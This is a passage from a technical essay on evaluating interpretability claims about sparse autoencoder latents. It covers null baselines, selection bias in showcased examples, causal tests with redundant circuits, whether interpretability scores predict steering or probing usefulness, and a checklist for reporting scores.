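For real dictionaries, t is usually unknown, but setting it to 100% gives the smallest share consistent with the data. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, at least two thirds of fully trained latents scored above 0.7, compared with about 30% of latents with a frozen encoder. The smallest share is therefore (0.67 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or just over half, with a sampling error of about 10 points either way. This suggests that at least half of the trained latents have firing patterns that are easier to describe than random ones.

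### Picking the best examples

Papers often illustrate a method with its most convincing units. If each null unit passes with probability b, the chance that at least one of n independent null units passes is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With b = 5% and n = 50, the probability that at least one meaningless unit looks interpretable is 0.92. A researcher who inspects 50 such units and shows the best one will therefore usually have a good example.

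If half of the 50 units were meaningful, the chance of finding at least one that passes would be almost 1, compared with 0.92 if none were. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.08, so finding one unit that passes is hardly any evidence that a layer contains meaningful units.

The chance that a passing unit is meaningful depends on the share of all units that are meaningful, not on how many units were inspected. If 1% of units are meaningful, and 90% of those pass along with 5% of the null units, only about 15% of passing units are meaningful and the rest passed by chance.

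To keep the chance of a false example among 50 null units below 5%, the pass mark must be one that only 0.1% of null units reach. Confirming that rate would take about 3,000 null units with no passes. It is usually more practical to draw units at random and report all of them, or to show the best real unit next to the best of 50 null units, picked in the same way.

Choosing the highest-scoring units is also a problem when scores are noisy, because some units score highest by luck. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the top ten latents can change from one sample of passages to the next. Researchers who want to study the best units should therefore choose them using one sample and report their scores from another.

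### What the calculations assume

These calculations sort units into two groups, meaningful and null. But a unit can respond mostly to one concept and slightly to several others, so the estimated share of meaningful units depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff between the groups.

They also assume that the meaningless units in a dictionary pass as often as the null units do. This could easily be wrong. For example, random directions without a threshold are active on far more tokens than latents are. The null units should therefore be active as often as the units they are compared with.

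The pass rate of meaningful units is the hardest quantity to obtain, because it requires units whose meaning is known. De Schamphelaere and colleagues provide the closest measurement, 61% for directions with known concepts. Their judge had to choose among ten concepts, so the figure doesn't apply to other tests, but it suggests that a 90% pass rate may be optimistic.

The standard errors are valid only if the units are independent. Two hundred latents that include many near-duplicates provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. Random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations can have the same problem, because nearly all of them may point the same way.

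### Whether a high base rate makes a label false

A random direction can have an accurate description. If it responds only to legal text, "legal text" is the right label, even if many other random directions also have good labels. Token detectors in untrained transformers can also have accurate labels. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones.

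This defence works for labels that researchers have tested on a wide range of text. It is weaker for labels based on top examples, because a random direction's top sentences can share a theme that its other activations don't follow. If most random directions pass a test that uses only top examples, passing it is probably weak evidence that a label is accurate in general. Measuring precision and sensitivity on new text would show whether a particular unit's label is accurate, and this doesn't require a null.

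A description can fit a feature well even if the network never uses that feature, so claims that go beyond the label need further evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sorts such claims into six levels. The weakest are that the activations contain the feature, and probes can support those. The strongest are that the feature helps to explain how the network produces its output, and researchers can support those only by changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

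*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes four sources of error: measuring one thing and claiming another, random variation in the results, a type of explanation that fits the network poorly, and several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. Comparisons with null networks help most with the first, but they can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well.

The paper excludes exploratory research from its recommendations. A researcher can read top examples to get ideas for later experiments without a base rate, but needs one to present the theme in those examples as a finding.

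### Causal tests and their own nulls

Experiments that change a unit and observe the output can give good results even for null units, though they seem a natural way to test what a network uses. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained one. In GPT-2 XL, neurons chosen by their descriptions mostly had no more influence than randomly chosen neurons.

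Causal editing separated some nulls that description scores did not, because editing depends on the decoder directions. The SAE with a fully frozen decoder scored about 0.55 on causal editing, barely better than an edit with no effect.

Several answers can also pass the same causal test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X.

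| Nodes kept | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits pass perfectly, and choosing the smallest still leaves two. A different experiment distinguishes all three. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the output to 1, and so does setting B to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts both results.

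The same redundancy can make an important unit look unimportant. Removing A alone never changes the output, because B does the same job, and large networks often have backup pathways of this kind. The paper also cites exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, including in random networks.

Causal tests therefore deserve more weight than descriptions as evidence of what a network uses, but only if they include null comparisons and interventions that can distinguish between the competing explanations. Testing a description on new text is a more direct way to check a claim about what activates a unit.

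### Whether scores predict usefulness

Another way to judge interpretability scores is to check whether units with higher scores are more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this for steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream to push the model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

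A language model read descriptions of an SAE's latents and predicted which passages activate them. The SAE's interpretability score was the average accuracy of these predictions. For the steering score, a language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

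The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sparsity probably explains part of this, since it can affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its interval included zero.

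| Latents active per token | Correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 |
| About 80 | 0.35 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 320 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is statistically significant. Noise in the scores would weaken the correlations. The correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE are better for steering.

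The researchers then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability dropped to about zero. According to their outline of the method, this correlation compares interpretability with the gain from selection, not with the final steering score. SAEs that already steered well had less room to improve, which could by itself lower the correlation. The improvement in steering scores is stronger evidence than the missing correlation, and it shows that measuring latents' effect on the output helps to find ones that steer well.

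In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with ordinary probes trained on the activations themselves. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on separate test data.

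With plenty of balanced training data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training data were scarce or unbalanced. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average when some training labels were wrong, and it often generalised better to altered text.

These results concern SAEs as a tool and don't show that the latents' descriptions are false. An ordinary probe can use any direction in activation space, so it can do well even if those descriptions are accurate. The descriptions were of some use in a smaller experiment. For three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. In a task about the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for "mentions of living rooms"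 first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. They concluded that the third task needed all eight latents.

Interpretability scores are therefore only loosely related to usefulness, which needs its own baselines. Here the baseline was ordinary probes, and without them the SAE probes might have looked like a success. Steering results would similarly need to be compared with steering by random vectors of the same length.

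### What a report of a score should contain

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for automated scores: the corpus, how the test passages were selected, the number of independent draws, the explainer and its version, and at least one measure of stability. Chen adds the score of the best rule that ignores the descriptions, measured on the same passages. Together with the calculations above, this suggests that a report should contain the following:

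- **The claim.** State whether the score is meant to support the label, the importance of the direction, the effect of training or the network's use of the feature.
- **The units.** Give the number inspected, how they were chosen and which were excluded. Requiring ten activating passages per latent removed about half of the latents in one of van der Ben and colleagues' experiments.
- **A matched null.** Use one that fits the claim, with the same activation frequency, corpus, explainer, scorer and selection rule. Some nulls are cheap, since rotating a layer's activations requires no retraining.
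- **Separate test passages.** Chen found that EleutherAI's current scoring software also shows the explainer 10 of the 50 test passages.
- **Controls for the description.** Include the score with shuffled descriptions and the score of the best rule that ignores them.
- **Full distributions.** Publish all the scores for units and nulls, so that readers can compute pass rates for any pass mark.
- **Uncertainty.** Repeat the test with several draws of passages and, for trained nulls, several random seeds.
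- **Weak activations and misses.** Report precision across the whole range of activation, and sensitivity on text that fits the description.

A report on an SAE could then read as follows, with made-up numbers. Of 200 latents drawn at random, 144 met a threshold fixed in advance (72%), compared with 60 of 200 random directions with the same activation frequency (30%) and 8 of 200 latents with shuffled descriptions (4%). Across five draws of passages, the latents' pass rate ranged from 69% to 75%. The descriptions therefore carry information, and the latents are easier to describe than random directions in this layer. The researchers did not test an untrained network or change any activations, so they do not claim that training created the features or that the model uses them.
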